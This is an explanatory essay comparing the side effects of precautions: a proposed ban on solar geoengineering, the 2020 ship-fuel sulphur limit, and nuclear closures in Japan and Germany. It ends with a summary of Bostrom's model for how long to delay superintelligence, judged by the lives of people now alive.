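The political argument sets a very high standard, since the poorest countries have no veto over greenhouse gas emissions either, and those emissions are already changing their climate without their consent. Biermann and colleagues reasonably answer that one injustice doesn't excuse another, but this doesn't settle which injustice would harm those countries more. A voluntary treaty is also weak in practice because the governments most willing to act alone are the least likely to sign.

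### What a ban would give up

The case against a ban is that it would give up protection from warming. By 2025 the Earth had warmed by 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, and current emissions point to about 2°C by 2050, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing from POST, the British Parliament's science office. Warming could be much worse if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Carbon dioxide that would eventually cause 2°C of warming at a climate sensitivity of 3°C would cause 3°C at a sensitivity of 4.5°C. Both of Weitzman's illustrative curves gave a 15% chance of a sensitivity of at least 4.5°C.

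Emissions cuts and carbon removal take decades to have much effect on temperature, whereas in simulations solar geoengineering cools the planet within a few years. Governments that had banned its development would have no tested method if they later wanted one. They could repeal the ban, but would still have to wait for aircraft, experiments and international agreements.

Supporters also worry about tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in ways that are hard to reverse. In simulations, the particles slow the loss of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets and reduce the weakening of the Atlantic's main current. Whether the particles could prevent a tipping point remains very uncertain, as one critic stresses in Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023).

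People usually treat harm that comes from acting (an error of commission) as worse than harm that comes from failing to act (an error of omission), partly because it attracts more blame. In *The Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering*, the economists Zeckhauser and Wagner argue that this leads people to judge the choice of whether to use solar geoengineering unfairly, and they want governments to give the two kinds of error equal weight.

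One example is a cancer patient who could join a trial of a risky treatment. For every 100 patients, the treatment would kill an extra 4 but save 6 who would otherwise have died of cancer, so a patient who wants the best chance of survival should join. A doctor who counts a death from treatment as twice as bad as a death from cancer would weigh a harm of 8 against a benefit of 6 and advise against joining. If patients followed that advice, two more in every 100 would die.

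The example works because the patient bears both risks and can consent to them. Solar geoengineering might protect one country from heat while reducing another's rainfall, and giving the two risks equal weight does not settle whether one group may impose that risk on another. The argument also assumes that governments should choose the option with the best expected result, which requires at least rough probabilities. Zeckhauser and Wagner themselves say that both warming and geoengineering have some consequences nobody has thought of yet.

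They also treat refusing geoengineering as letting temperatures rise unchecked, and set aside the possibility that geoengineering would weaken emissions cuts. If geoengineering did weaken them, the extra warming would count as an error of commission.

They also make the more surprising claim that greater uncertainty about the harm from geoengineering makes it *more* attractive. They base this on a model they were still developing, and attribute it to a correlation between uncertainty about geoengineering and uncertainty about climate change. But that correlation alone cannot change the average result of a fixed programme, which is the average damage it prevents minus the average damage it causes. In their model, people first test the technology on a small scale and then decide how much to use. That could explain the result, because greater uncertainty can make an option more valuable if people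 can test it and abandon it when the results are bad. They could not abandon a programme that way once it had masked a degree of warming.

Zeckhauser and Wagner recommend research now, followed by experiments if the research finds nothing alarming, which is more modest than deployment. Equal weighting supports this well enough, since small experiments impose little risk on people who have not agreed to it.

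### Comparing a world with it and a world without it

*Solar Radiation Modification* (Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues, 2022) uses the risk-risk method to compare a world that relies on emissions cuts, carbon removal and adaptation with one that also uses solar geoengineering. Wiener, who had developed the method with Graham, was a co-author.

In most of the reviewed climate simulations, a world with geoengineering has fewer extremes of heat and rainfall, less melting ice and weaker tropical storms than a world without it. The evidence on harvests is mixed, because crops would suffer less from heat but would also get less direct sunlight and, in some places, less rain. Stratospheric aerosol injection would also add hazards. For example, it could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by 25 to 50 years. The oceans would keep acidifying with or without geoengineering if carbon dioxide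 kept rising.

The team then ranked the side effects of a small programme by likelihood and severity. They were most concerned about shifts in regional rainfall, especially in the Asian monsoon, because these seemed fairly likely and potentially very harmful. International conflict or a termination shock could be disastrous, but they thought good planning could make either less likely. They describe these rankings as speculative.

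To show how the risks depend on emissions, they described three possible futures, each with geoengineering starting in 2040 at about 1.5°C of warming.

| Scenario | Emissions | Geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| Peak shaving | Steep cuts, with carbon removal | Holds warming at 1.5°C, then winds down |
| Half-warming | Moderate cuts | Halves the warming, with no planned end |
| Dependency | Very few cuts | Grows all century to hold warming at 1.5°C |

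Felgenhauer and colleagues expect each extra unit of cooling to remove less climate risk than the one before, while most side effects get worse. Total risk is lowest when one more unit would add as much risk as it removed. They suggest this may happen with a low or moderate amount of geoengineering combined with steep emissions cuts, as in peak shaving.

A small solar geoengineering programme is better than none if its side effects are slight at first, but the best amount could be zero if much of the danger arrives as soon as anybody starts. Felgenhauer and colleagues think the risk of international conflict may rise fastest at the beginning, and conflict over who controls the programme is close to what worries Biermann and colleagues. The case for a small programme is therefore weaker when the feared side effects are political than when they are physical.

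Critics object that risk-risk comparisons favour deployment from the outset. One, writing on Legal Planet, complains that they tend to present solar geoengineering as the only alternative to climate damage. An analyst who assumes that emissions will stay high rules out steeper cuts, and cooling the planet will then usually look better than enduring the heat. The critic also notes that governments might use the technology for reasons unrelated to climate risk, such as to justify selling fossil fuels for longer.

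This objection applies only partly to Felgenhauer and colleagues. Their scenarios cover very different levels of emissions, and they compare them with futures that rely on emissions cuts alone, including one that meets the 1.5°C goal. But they treat emissions mainly as background to the decision about geoengineering, and the risk that geoengineering will weaken emissions cuts as one side effect among many. That side effect could reverse the result of the comparison, since Estrada and colleagues found geoengineering harmful much more often when nobody cuts emissions.

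Felgenhauer and colleagues cite a list of ten studies that found no sign that geoengineering displaces emissions cuts. In some of them, the risks of geoengineering made people more eager to cut emissions. But in related research on public opinion, support for cuts could fall when people heard geoengineering described as *the* solution, though not when they heard it described as part of a larger plan. Studies of public opinion are also weak evidence of what oil companies and their allies in government would do.

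Steeper emissions cuts would be better than either option, but refusing geoengineering doesn't by itself produce them. A fair comparison would pair each choice with the cuts that would probably accompany it. The case for a ban is strong if the ban makes governments cut emissions considerably faster, and much weaker if they go on as before. There is little direct evidence about which would happen.

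### Whether precaution can restrain research

The non-use agreement would stop work on the technology long before anyone could use it, so it matters whether the precautionary principle can justify restricting research. Davies and Vinders examined this question under EU law. Research grants funded their work, including one for an EU project on the conditions for responsible geoengineering research.

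In EU law, the precautionary principle applies when there is scientific reason to fear serious harm but no certainty that it will occur. Officials must survey the existing science as completely as they can before they decide. Accepting a risk remains a political choice, within limits, so officials are often allowed to act with caution but rarely required to.

Research is normally the cautious response to uncertainty, and nobody had yet used the precautionary principle to restrain it. Small experiments need not have a significant physical effect on the wider environment. Opponents fear that research will build momentum towards deployment, weaken the public's will to cut emissions, or alarm rival countries. Davies and Vinders compare blocking research on these grounds to refusing to study a new lung cancer treatment in case it discourages smokers from quitting.

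They conclude that the principle can cover political dangers like these if the dangers are plausible and more than hypothetical, and they think the fears on both sides pass that test. But any restriction would have to be proportionate. Before blocking research, the EU would have to consider whether it could manage the dangers by milder means, such as keeping emissions targets legally separate from geoengineering or seeking international agreement on how to handle the results. It would also have to distinguish computer modelling from developing spraying equipment. On this reading, the principle could justify limits on some research, but a blanket ban would be hard to defend.

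Davies and Vinders also argue that officials must assess the risks of inaction. They criticise expert advice to the European Commission in 2024 for covering the dangers of geoengineering but not the danger of being unprepared if emissions cuts failed. In their view, the experts confused the safety of a low-emissions world with the chance of reaching it. A plan that depends entirely on reaching that world may be unsafe even if the world itself would be safe.

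Davies and Vinders' conclusion about permanence matters most for the non-use campaign. They consider any permanent decision on geoengineering unlawful, whether it forbids the technology or commits the EU to it, because EU courts require governments to review precautionary measures as knowledge changes. Church wants a permanent EU ban, which would fail this test, but a renewable moratorium could pass it. However, a ban open to review is a weaker signal that emissions must fall. These are scholars' arguments about EU institutions, and they would not bind the African and Pacific governments that most strongly support non-use.

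### Geoengineering as the likeliest route to catastrophe

*Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, a 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, argues against the technology on the grounds that climate change is not an emergency. Most opponents think it is. The essay's writer used to support research on solar geoengineering but now doubts that even research is wise.

He argues that warming has been slow by human standards and that societies have adapted faster than it has harmed them. For example, deaths from climate disasters have fallen dramatically over the long run. He expects wealth and technology to keep protecting people as long as the climate changes gradually. But a termination shock would compress decades of change into a few years. He therefore considers geoengineering the most likely path to catastrophic climate change, and perhaps the only plausible one.

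He also expects governments to use solar geoengineering when they shouldn't. Supporters describe it as something to hold in reserve for an emergency, but nobody has agreed on what would count as one. Many activists say the emergency has already arrived, and voters dislike expensive climate policies. He thinks a government under pressure might easily choose the cheap option after a disaster that had little to do with climate change.

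The warning about false emergencies is persuasive, and it gives governments a reason to agree on conditions for use before a crisis. His larger conclusion depends on two weaker assumptions. The first is that gradual warming cannot become catastrophic. Successful adaptation to about 1.5°C of warming is poor evidence that societies could adapt to 4 or 5°C, and supporters want the technology in case the climate is very sensitive. The second is that a large programme would stop and stay stopped, which Parker and Irvine think governments could make very unlikely. His argument is strongest if the climate proves no more sensitive than expected, because the world would then have risked a shock for protection it could have managed without.

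### Bans, research and private ventures in late 2026

Governments had not reached a non-use agreement by May 2026, though Church reports a series of supportive decisions by African ministers and growing support among Pacific island states. The main international restriction is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity (reproduced in Roguski, *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity*, 2026). It asks governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small, controlled scientific studies. The decision was still in place when the convention's members met in Yerevan in October 2026, and possible changes to it were under discussion. The meeting ended on 31 October with nearly 50 decisions on biodiversity (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity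 Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026).

Governments have also disagreed about whether to study the technology. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2019, the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a proposal to assess geoengineering. At a later assembly, African countries joined Mexico, Colombia, Fiji and Vanuatu to defeat a Swiss resolution calling for more research, as Mulugetta, Bhebhe and Hällström recount in *Solar Geoengineering Is a Dangerous Distraction*. A working paper published by the UN Environment Programme in May 2026 concluded that the evidence does not support solar geoengineering as a viable climate solution, but still called for more research.

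Research continues on a small scale. POST puts worldwide funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, or about $18 million a year, half of it public. In 2025, companies and philanthropists contributed over $60 million. The British government opposes deployment but supports research, and its funding agency ARIA is paying for five small outdoor experiments. Even a medium-sized experiment would release no more than 1,000 tonnes of material, one five-thousandth of the yearly amount in the simulations by Trisos and colleagues. Such experiments can test particles and equipment, but not how a full programme would affect the monsoon.

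Private companies are pursuing solar geoengineering faster than governments are regulating it. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American startup, has raised $60 million in venture capital, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. Make Sunsets, a Californian company, has released 213 balloons and sells "cooling credits" for their supposed benefit, although the releases are too small to affect the climate measurably. Its early launches over Mexico led the Mexican government to ban solar geoengineering. Meanwhile, opposition from community and campaign groups has stopped planned university experiments in Britain and Sweden.

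## Cleaner ship fuel and closed nuclear plants

Estimates of what would happen if a geoengineering programme stopped or governments banned one come almost entirely from models. But governments have already taken some other precautions, whose side effects researchers can estimate from satellite data, power plant records and death records. In 2020, ships around the world switched to cleaner fuel, which removed pollution that had been cooling the planet. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan and Germany shut down reactors and burned more fossil fuel instead.

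The ship-fuel rule is only loosely a precaution, because scientists already knew that sulphur pollution kills people. It is still a good test of the risk-risk argument, since its side effect resembles a small termination shock.

### The 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel

Most ships used to burn heavy fuel oil, a high-sulphur residue of oil refining. On 1 January 2020 the United Nations shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), lowered the limit on sulphur in ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% by weight. Some coastal zones already had a limit of 0.1%. Shipowners could comply by buying cleaner fuel or by fitting devices that wash sulphur out of the exhaust. The IMO expected the rule to cut ships' sulphur oxide emissions by 77%, or about 8.5 million tonnes. The rule cut total worldwide sulphur dioxide emissions by about 10%, according to Eco-Business' *How low-sulphur shipping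 rules are affecting global warming*.

Sulphur dioxide from a ship's funnel turns into sulphate particles, and water vapour condenses on them. When a cloud has more particles, the same amount of water forms more and smaller droplets, which together reflect more sunlight. The particles can also change how much water clouds hold and how much of the sky they cover. Under the right conditions, a ship leaves a bright line in the clouds behind it, called a ship-track. Rain washes the particles out within days, so the clouds dim almost as soon as ships switch to cleaner fuel.

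Yuan, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Global Reduction in Ship-tracks from Sulfur Regulations for Shipping Fuel*, trained a deep learning model to find these lines in satellite images. They found fewer in 2020 than at any other time in recent decades, although the pandemic had also reduced shipping. They estimated that the rule had increased the energy the Earth absorbs by 0.02 to 0.22 watts per square metre, a change climate scientists call a forcing. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air causes a forcing of nearly 4 watts per square metre.

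### How much the ship-fuel rule warmed the planet

In 2024 the same group (Yuan, Song and colleagues) published a higher and much more prominent estimate in *Abrupt Reduction in Shipping Emission as an Inadvertent Geoengineering Termination Shock*. They used a model of how particles move through the air to calculate how many cloud droplets the rule had removed, and satellite observations of many ship-tracks to work out how clouds respond to such a change. They estimated a forcing of 0.2 ± 0.11 watts per square metre, averaged over the world's oceans. About 40% of it came from larger, less reflective droplets and 60% from reduced cloud cover. In the North Atlantic, which has some of the busiest shipping lanes, the forcing was 0.56 watts per square metre.

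Using a simple energy balance model, Yuan and colleagues estimated that the 0.2 watts would cause about 0.16°C of warming with a timescale of seven years. They calculated that this was equivalent to 0.24°C per decade, enough to temporarily more than double the rate of warming since 1980. They also thought this warming was consistent with the record heat of 2023.

Other scientists accepted the forcing estimate more readily than the warming estimate. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, published comments from scientists, one of whom pointed out that the 0.2 watts is an average over the ocean only. Oceans cover about 71% of the Earth, so the average over the whole planet is about 0.14, close to other estimates. The same scientist suspected that Yuan and colleagues had counted some of the warming twice, because they had added their calculated warming to temperatures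 observed in 2020, which already included some of the rule's effect. The match with 2023 depended on this addition.

Full climate models give less warming. In *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, Jordan and Henry first ran a British climate model with the sea temperature held fixed to isolate the forcing, which was 0.139 ± 0.019 watts per square metre. When they let the ocean respond, the simulated world warmed by just under 0.05°C, according to the shipping site Sea and Job.

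Jordan and Henry's model has almost the same forcing as Yuan and colleagues' ocean figure averaged over the whole planet, but produces only about a third as much warming. Part of the gap arises because Yuan and colleagues used the ocean average as if it were global. With 0.14 watts per square metre instead of 0.2, their simple model would give about 0.11°C. That model also leaves out the heat the deep ocean absorbs, which slows warming at the surface. The lower temperature estimate is therefore more believable, even if Yuan and colleagues are right about the clouds.

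Most estimates of the forcing itself are 0.14 watts or less. Yoshioka (2024) found 0.13 with the HadGEM3 model. This agrees well with Jordan and Henry's result, but their model is built on HadGEM3, so the two results are not really independent. *Multi-model effective radiative forcing of the 2020 sulfur cap for shipping* (Skeie, Byrom and colleagues, 2024) reduces the risk of such shared errors by using four global climate models and a chemical transport model. *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration* (Samset, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) later reviewed several such studies and put the forcing at 0.05 to 0.10 watts. It adds that researchers still dispute how much of the warming between 2020 and 2023 the rule caused.

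*Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*, a preprint from May 2026, challenges this lower range. Climate models divide the world into boxes much wider than a ship's plume, so they rely on rough approximations of what happens to the sulphur before it spreads out. The preprint varies those approximations and concludes that the forcing could be two to four times the consensus of about 0.10 watts. If warming rose in proportion, a rough extension of Jordan and Henry's result would put it between 0.07 and 0.14°C. The experiments use a single climate model from the same family as Jordan and Henry's, and one referee noted that estimates of aerosol forcing are very uncertain in general. It is too early to prefer this result to the others, but it shows that models can agree because they share an approximation.

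Direct measurement is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Yuan and colleagues calculate that the rule removed, on average, half a droplet of the about 28 in each cubic centimetre of low cloud. Clouds naturally vary by much more than that. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore describe the forcing as "large but hard to detect" in *Radiative forcing from the 2020 shipping fuel regulation is large*.

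### Whether it was a termination shock

Yuan and colleagues' term "termination shock" accurately describes the mechanism. Pollution from ships had been accidentally masking some warming, and most of that masking ended within a short time. In this case, though, it ended because of a precaution, the switch to cleaner fuel.

The term "termination shock" overstates the size of the ship-fuel effect. Most estimates of the warming are below, or only slightly above, Parker and Irvine's 0.1°C threshold for a significant shock.

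The rule still had a far larger effect than any geoengineering experiment that scientists have seriously proposed. The US National Academies recommended that no outdoor experiment change the global temperature by more than a ten-millionth of a degree. Even 0.05°C of warming is half a million times that limit. Mongabay's *Shipping emissions reduction sheds light on marine cloud geoengineering* (2024) describes the rule change as the clearest test so far of marine cloud brightening, a form of solar geoengineering that would spray particles into low clouds over the sea.

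Yuan and colleagues estimate that the fuel change produced a forcing of 0.32 watts per square metre in the northern hemisphere and only 0.1 in the southern, because most ships sail in the north. A similar imbalance would be a problem for deliberate cloud brightening, because heating or cooling one hemisphere more than the other can shift monsoons and other rainfall. A programme large enough to slow global warming would also need a much stronger forcing than the fuel change produced.

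### The deaths that cleaner fuel prevents

Sulphur pollution contributes to asthma and to heart and lung disease, especially near ports and coasts. The IMO cites a study that Finland submitted in 2016, which estimated that failing to tighten the limit in 2020 would contribute to more than 570,000 additional premature deaths by 2025, or roughly 100,000 a year. This was a forecast, and nobody can count the deaths that cleaner air prevented.

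The extra warming would have to kill about 100,000 people a year to cancel that benefit. If 0.05°C killed that many, and deaths rose in proportion to warming, the 1.4°C of warming since pre-industrial times would be killing nearly 3 million people a year. With Yuan and colleagues' figure of 0.16°C, the total would be nearly 900,000. Both totals would be lower if harm grows faster than temperature, as it probably does, because the latest fraction of a degree would then do more damage than an equal fraction did earlier. The rule looks clearly worthwhile if Jordan and Henry are right about the warming, and probably worthwhile if Yuan and colleagues are.

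Another reason not to regret the rule is that dirty fuel would have hidden the warming only while ships kept burning it, and they would have kept adding carbon dioxide. Clean Air Fund's *Cutting shipping emissions and global warming* argues that uncertainty about the climate effect should not delay cleaning the air, and that governments should plan for air quality and climate together. The Clean Air Fund is a charity that campaigns for cleaner air, but the health figures support its argument.

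### Warming unmasked by cleaner air in East Asia

Air pollution on land has masked more warming than pollution from ships has. Samset and colleagues cite an assessment that all the particles people put into the air were cooling the Earth's surface by 0.4°C in 2019, mostly through their effect on clouds. China had been one of the largest sources, but from the early 2010s it cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by about 75%, or 20 million tonnes a year, which is more than twice the reduction from shipping.

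Samset and colleagues estimated the clean-up's effect on temperatures by comparing two sets of simulations in eight climate models. In one set, air pollution stayed high everywhere. The other differed only in that East Asia adopted strong air quality policies. Each model ran both versions ten times because natural variation in the weather could easily hide such a small effect in a single run. The simulated reduction did not reach 20 million tonnes a year until 2035 to 2049, so the researchers used those years to represent what had already happened in the real world.

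The clean-up warmed the planet by 0.07°C (±0.05°C). One model showed 0.15°C of warming and another showed slight cooling, mainly because the models simulate clouds over the North Pacific differently. The effect was much stronger near the source, with about 1°C of seasonal warming in parts of eastern and northern China.

Samset and colleagues also examined whether the clean-up could explain why global warming has sped up. The long-term rate was 0.18°C per decade from 1980 to 2009 and, with natural variation removed, rose to about 0.25°C after 2010. The clean-up could account for up to 0.05°C per decade, which is most of the difference. They call this an upper limit because it assumes that all the warming from the clean-up has already arrived. The extra warming in the simulations also appears over the North Pacific, where observed warming has accelerated. This is good supporting evidence, but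 natural cycles in the Pacific changed over the same years and could have produced some of the pattern.

The effect should fade, because China has less than 10 million tonnes a year left to cut. Other countries still have dirty air, though, and will unmask more warming as they clean it. The 0.4°C is roughly how much warming pollution was masking in 2019. That is less than half of the 1°C in the worked example of a sudden stop, and it will return over decades unless every country cleans its air at once. Keeping the pollution would be a very poor form of geoengineering, because it harms the people who breathe it.

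### Electricity prices and winter deaths in Japan

Nuclear closures are closer to the kind of precaution Sunstein wrote about, because governments shut working plants to avoid accidents that might never happen. Japan stopped all its nuclear power production, which had supplied over 30% of its electricity, within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. Power companies replaced it mainly with imported coal, gas and oil, and raised prices to cover the cost.

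In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied how the higher prices affected health. They collected monthly data from 2007 to 2014 on electricity prices, household spending, weather and deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities, home to 28% of the population. Most Japanese homes outside the north use electricity for heating, so a household that cuts back on power in winter is usually turning down the heat.

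It was hard to separate the effect of prices from everything else that changed after a huge earthquake and tsunami. Each region had a single power company, which needed permission from the industry ministry to raise its household prices. Prices therefore rose in steps, with the timing and size varying by region. They usually rose most where companies had depended heavily on nuclear power.

| Region | Nuclear share before 2011 | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 |
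|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Neidell and colleagues found that households used less electricity within one or two months of each rise in electricity prices, and that consumption fell more in winter than at other times. They also found that cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. Hot weather made little difference, because air conditioning is so common in Japan. In the 21 cities, the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014. Scaled up to the whole country, the number is more than 4,500.

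Neidell and colleagues compare this with a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill 130 people. An earlier version of their study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

The deaths from the closures should be compared with those that future accidents would have caused, not with those from Fukushima, because closing reactors could not undo that accident. The figure of 130 deaths also covers only radiation, not the evacuation. Even so, the closures would have had to prevent about 35 accidents like Fukushima in four years for the radiation deaths avoided to match the deaths from higher prices.

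There are also reasons to doubt the estimate of 4,500 deaths. It assumes that people in small towns and the countryside respond to prices as people in large cities do. Prices rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, partly because oil was expensive in those years. If the estimate counts the whole price rise, it includes some deaths that expensive oil would have caused even without the closures. But it covers only the effect of price on people's exposure to cold, so it leaves out deaths from the additional air pollution.

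The winter deaths were also avoidable even with the reactors closed, because the government could have subsidised heating for people at risk, at taxpayers' expense. The harm came from both the closures and a decision about who would pay for them.

### Air pollution from Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany closed almost half of its nuclear plants immediately after Fukushima and planned to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the policy cost the country about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. It estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020).

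Jarvis and colleagues used hourly records of each power plant's output and a machine learning model to estimate how the plants would have run if Germany's reactors had stayed open. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because Germany's electricity system changed in many other ways after 2011. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the missing nuclear electricity. The researchers then calculated how much more pollution people breathed and how that would affect death rates.

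The final version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths. The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the earlier version, so it is best read as a rough indication of scale. The monetary cost also depends on the value assigned to a life. Dividing 70% of $12 billion by 1,100 gives about $7.6 million per death, and a lower value would reduce the total cost but not the number of deaths.

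The evidence for these deaths is less direct than for those in Japan. Neidell and colleagues found their effect in death records, whereas the German estimate applies well-established relationships between pollution and mortality to calculated changes in air pollution. No one could identify the victims. The estimate also assumes that Germany would have had much the same mix of wind, solar and coal power had the reactors stayed open. If closing them led the country to build renewables faster, the estimate is too high.

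Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. Nuclear risk may have a fat tail, meaning that the worst accident could be far worse than any so far. To offset 1,100 deaths a year, the phase-out would have to prevent an accident that killed 11,000 people once every ten years, or one that killed 110,000 once a century. An accident that deadly is conceivable near a large city, but it would have to be quite likely to justify the phase-out. Replacing reactors with coal plants also adds to climate change, which may have a fat tail too.

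### From thousands of deaths to a global catastrophe

The ship-fuel rule and the nuclear closures both had the kind of side effects that Sunstein and Wiener warned about. In Germany and Japan, the side effects of closing nuclear plants may well have been worse than the danger that governments were trying to avoid. Such risks are therefore hard to dismiss as debating points for opponents of regulation.

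But none of these precautions came close to causing a global catastrophe, which by Tang and Kemp's definition would kill at least 800 million people. Japan's nuclear closures killed a few thousand over four years. The ship-fuel rule probably saved far more people than it harmed.

The Japanese deaths are good evidence that officials can overlook a side effect, but they provide little evidence of how likely a catastrophic one is. Neidell and colleagues could measure the effect of electricity prices because prices changed many times in many places, and life went on normally enough for the statistics to be useful. There is no such record for a precaution that might cause one disaster in a century.

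The ship-fuel studies give more reason to be cautious about predicting side effects. Scientists knew the date of the change and roughly how much sulphur it removed, and they had satellite observations of the clouds throughout. Six years later, estimates of the forcing still range from 0.05 to 0.4 watts per square metre.

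## Delaying advanced AI, counted in the lives of people now alive

Closing Japan's reactors caused deaths by raising the price of electricity that people already used, whereas delaying superintelligence would cause deaths by delaying medicine that nobody has invented yet. Those deaths can't be counted from death records, so any estimate depends on assumptions about what the technology would do and how likely it is to kill everyone.

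In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) made such assumptions explicit and calculated how long it would be worth delaying superintelligence. He has written about its dangers for over a decade, but here he looks mainly at what people lose by going without it. He counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work.

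Bostrom prefers to compare developing superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison opponents of AI development often make. A roulette player can stay safe by refusing to pull the trigger, but people who refuse superintelligence will still die of something. In his comparison, humanity is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient at once. Without it, the risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The patient might also wait for a better surgeon, just as humanity might wait for safety research to make the launch of superintelligence less dangerous.

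### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average living person has 40 more years without it, roughly the difference between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If it is launched, he supposes that medicine could undo ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

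If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy after choosing it is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This exceeds 40 years if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit on *x* would be 33%.

Bostrom has said that calling a 97% risk acceptable could be highly misleading, although the table with these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He was replying to a reader who had taken the limit to mean that such a risk is acceptable, in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. He had only meant to correct opponents of AI who claim or imply that even a much smaller risk would shorten the average life.

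The 97% figure comes from comparing averages. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than a certain 40, but hardly anyone would take that gamble. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later. If the risk were 95% and fell by a tenth each year, waiting 15.5 years would maximize average lifespan.

### How long to wait

If research can make the launch of superintelligence safer, waiting reduces the risk from the launch, but people die in the meantime. Let *m* be the background hazard, the yearly chance that a person dies while superintelligence is not in use, *P* the transition risk, the one-off chance that launching it kills everyone, and *r* the share by which research reduces *P* each year.

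Suppose people put off the launch for a year. A share *m* of them die during that year. They miss out on a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost of waiting is *m* × (1 − *P*). The benefit is that the transition risk falls by *r* × *P*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

*r* × *P* > *m* × (1 − *P*), which is the same as *P* > *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*).

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*). If it starts at *P*₀ and falls steadily, that happens after

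*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*P*₀ × (*m* + *r*) ÷ *m*] years.

An average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a background risk of death of 2.5% a year. If the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 2.5 ÷ 12.5, or 20%, and the risk reaches it after about nine years. Bostrom's full formula also counts the years people live while they wait, which lowers the threshold slightly and extends the wait to 9.4 years.

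The same numbers show what happens to an average person under shorter and longer delays.

| Years of waiting | Chance of living until the launch | Transition risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 61% |
| 9 | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| 15 | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| 30 | 47% | 2% | 46% |

A thirty-year wait makes the launch very safe, but more than half of the people it was meant to protect die before it ends. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch changes little for delays between five and fifteen years, so launching a few years too early or too late does fairly little harm to people now alive.

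Bostrom's simplifying assumption of a constant 2.5% hazard makes the best wait look shorter than it should be. It gives the right average lifespan, but it makes people die more than three times as fast as they really do in the first years of a delay. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With a hazard of 0.75%, the threshold is about 7%, and the risk takes nearly twenty years to reach it. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait in this example is probably between nine and twenty years.

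The best length of delay also depends on the speed of safety research. If research cuts a 50% risk by 90% a year, the best wait is only 1.7 years, because most of the danger is soon gone. If research cuts it by 1% a year, the best choice in the simple model is to launch at once, because each year's research saves fewer people than die during the wait. Long waits make sense between these extremes, when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but noticeably. If the starting risk is 5%, it is best to launch immediately unless research is very fast.

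If safety research has no hope of making progress, that counts as a reason to launch advanced AI sooner, which is an uncomfortable conclusion. It follows from considering only people now alive, who will all die eventually if nobody ever launches advanced AI.

### Discounting, better lives and extra years

Bostrom then makes his estimate of the value of a long life more realistic. He first discounts the future by 3% a year, so later years of life count for less. Next he supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he uses estimates from health economics to reduce the value of extra years as a life gets longer. With his middle estimate, doubling the total value of someone's remaining years makes their life worth only about 1.7 times as much. This fits the fact that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill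 them immediately.

The table applies each step in turn to a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. The second column, calculated from his formulas, shows the limit when the only alternative is never to launch.

| What the model includes | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Also 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
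| Also life twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

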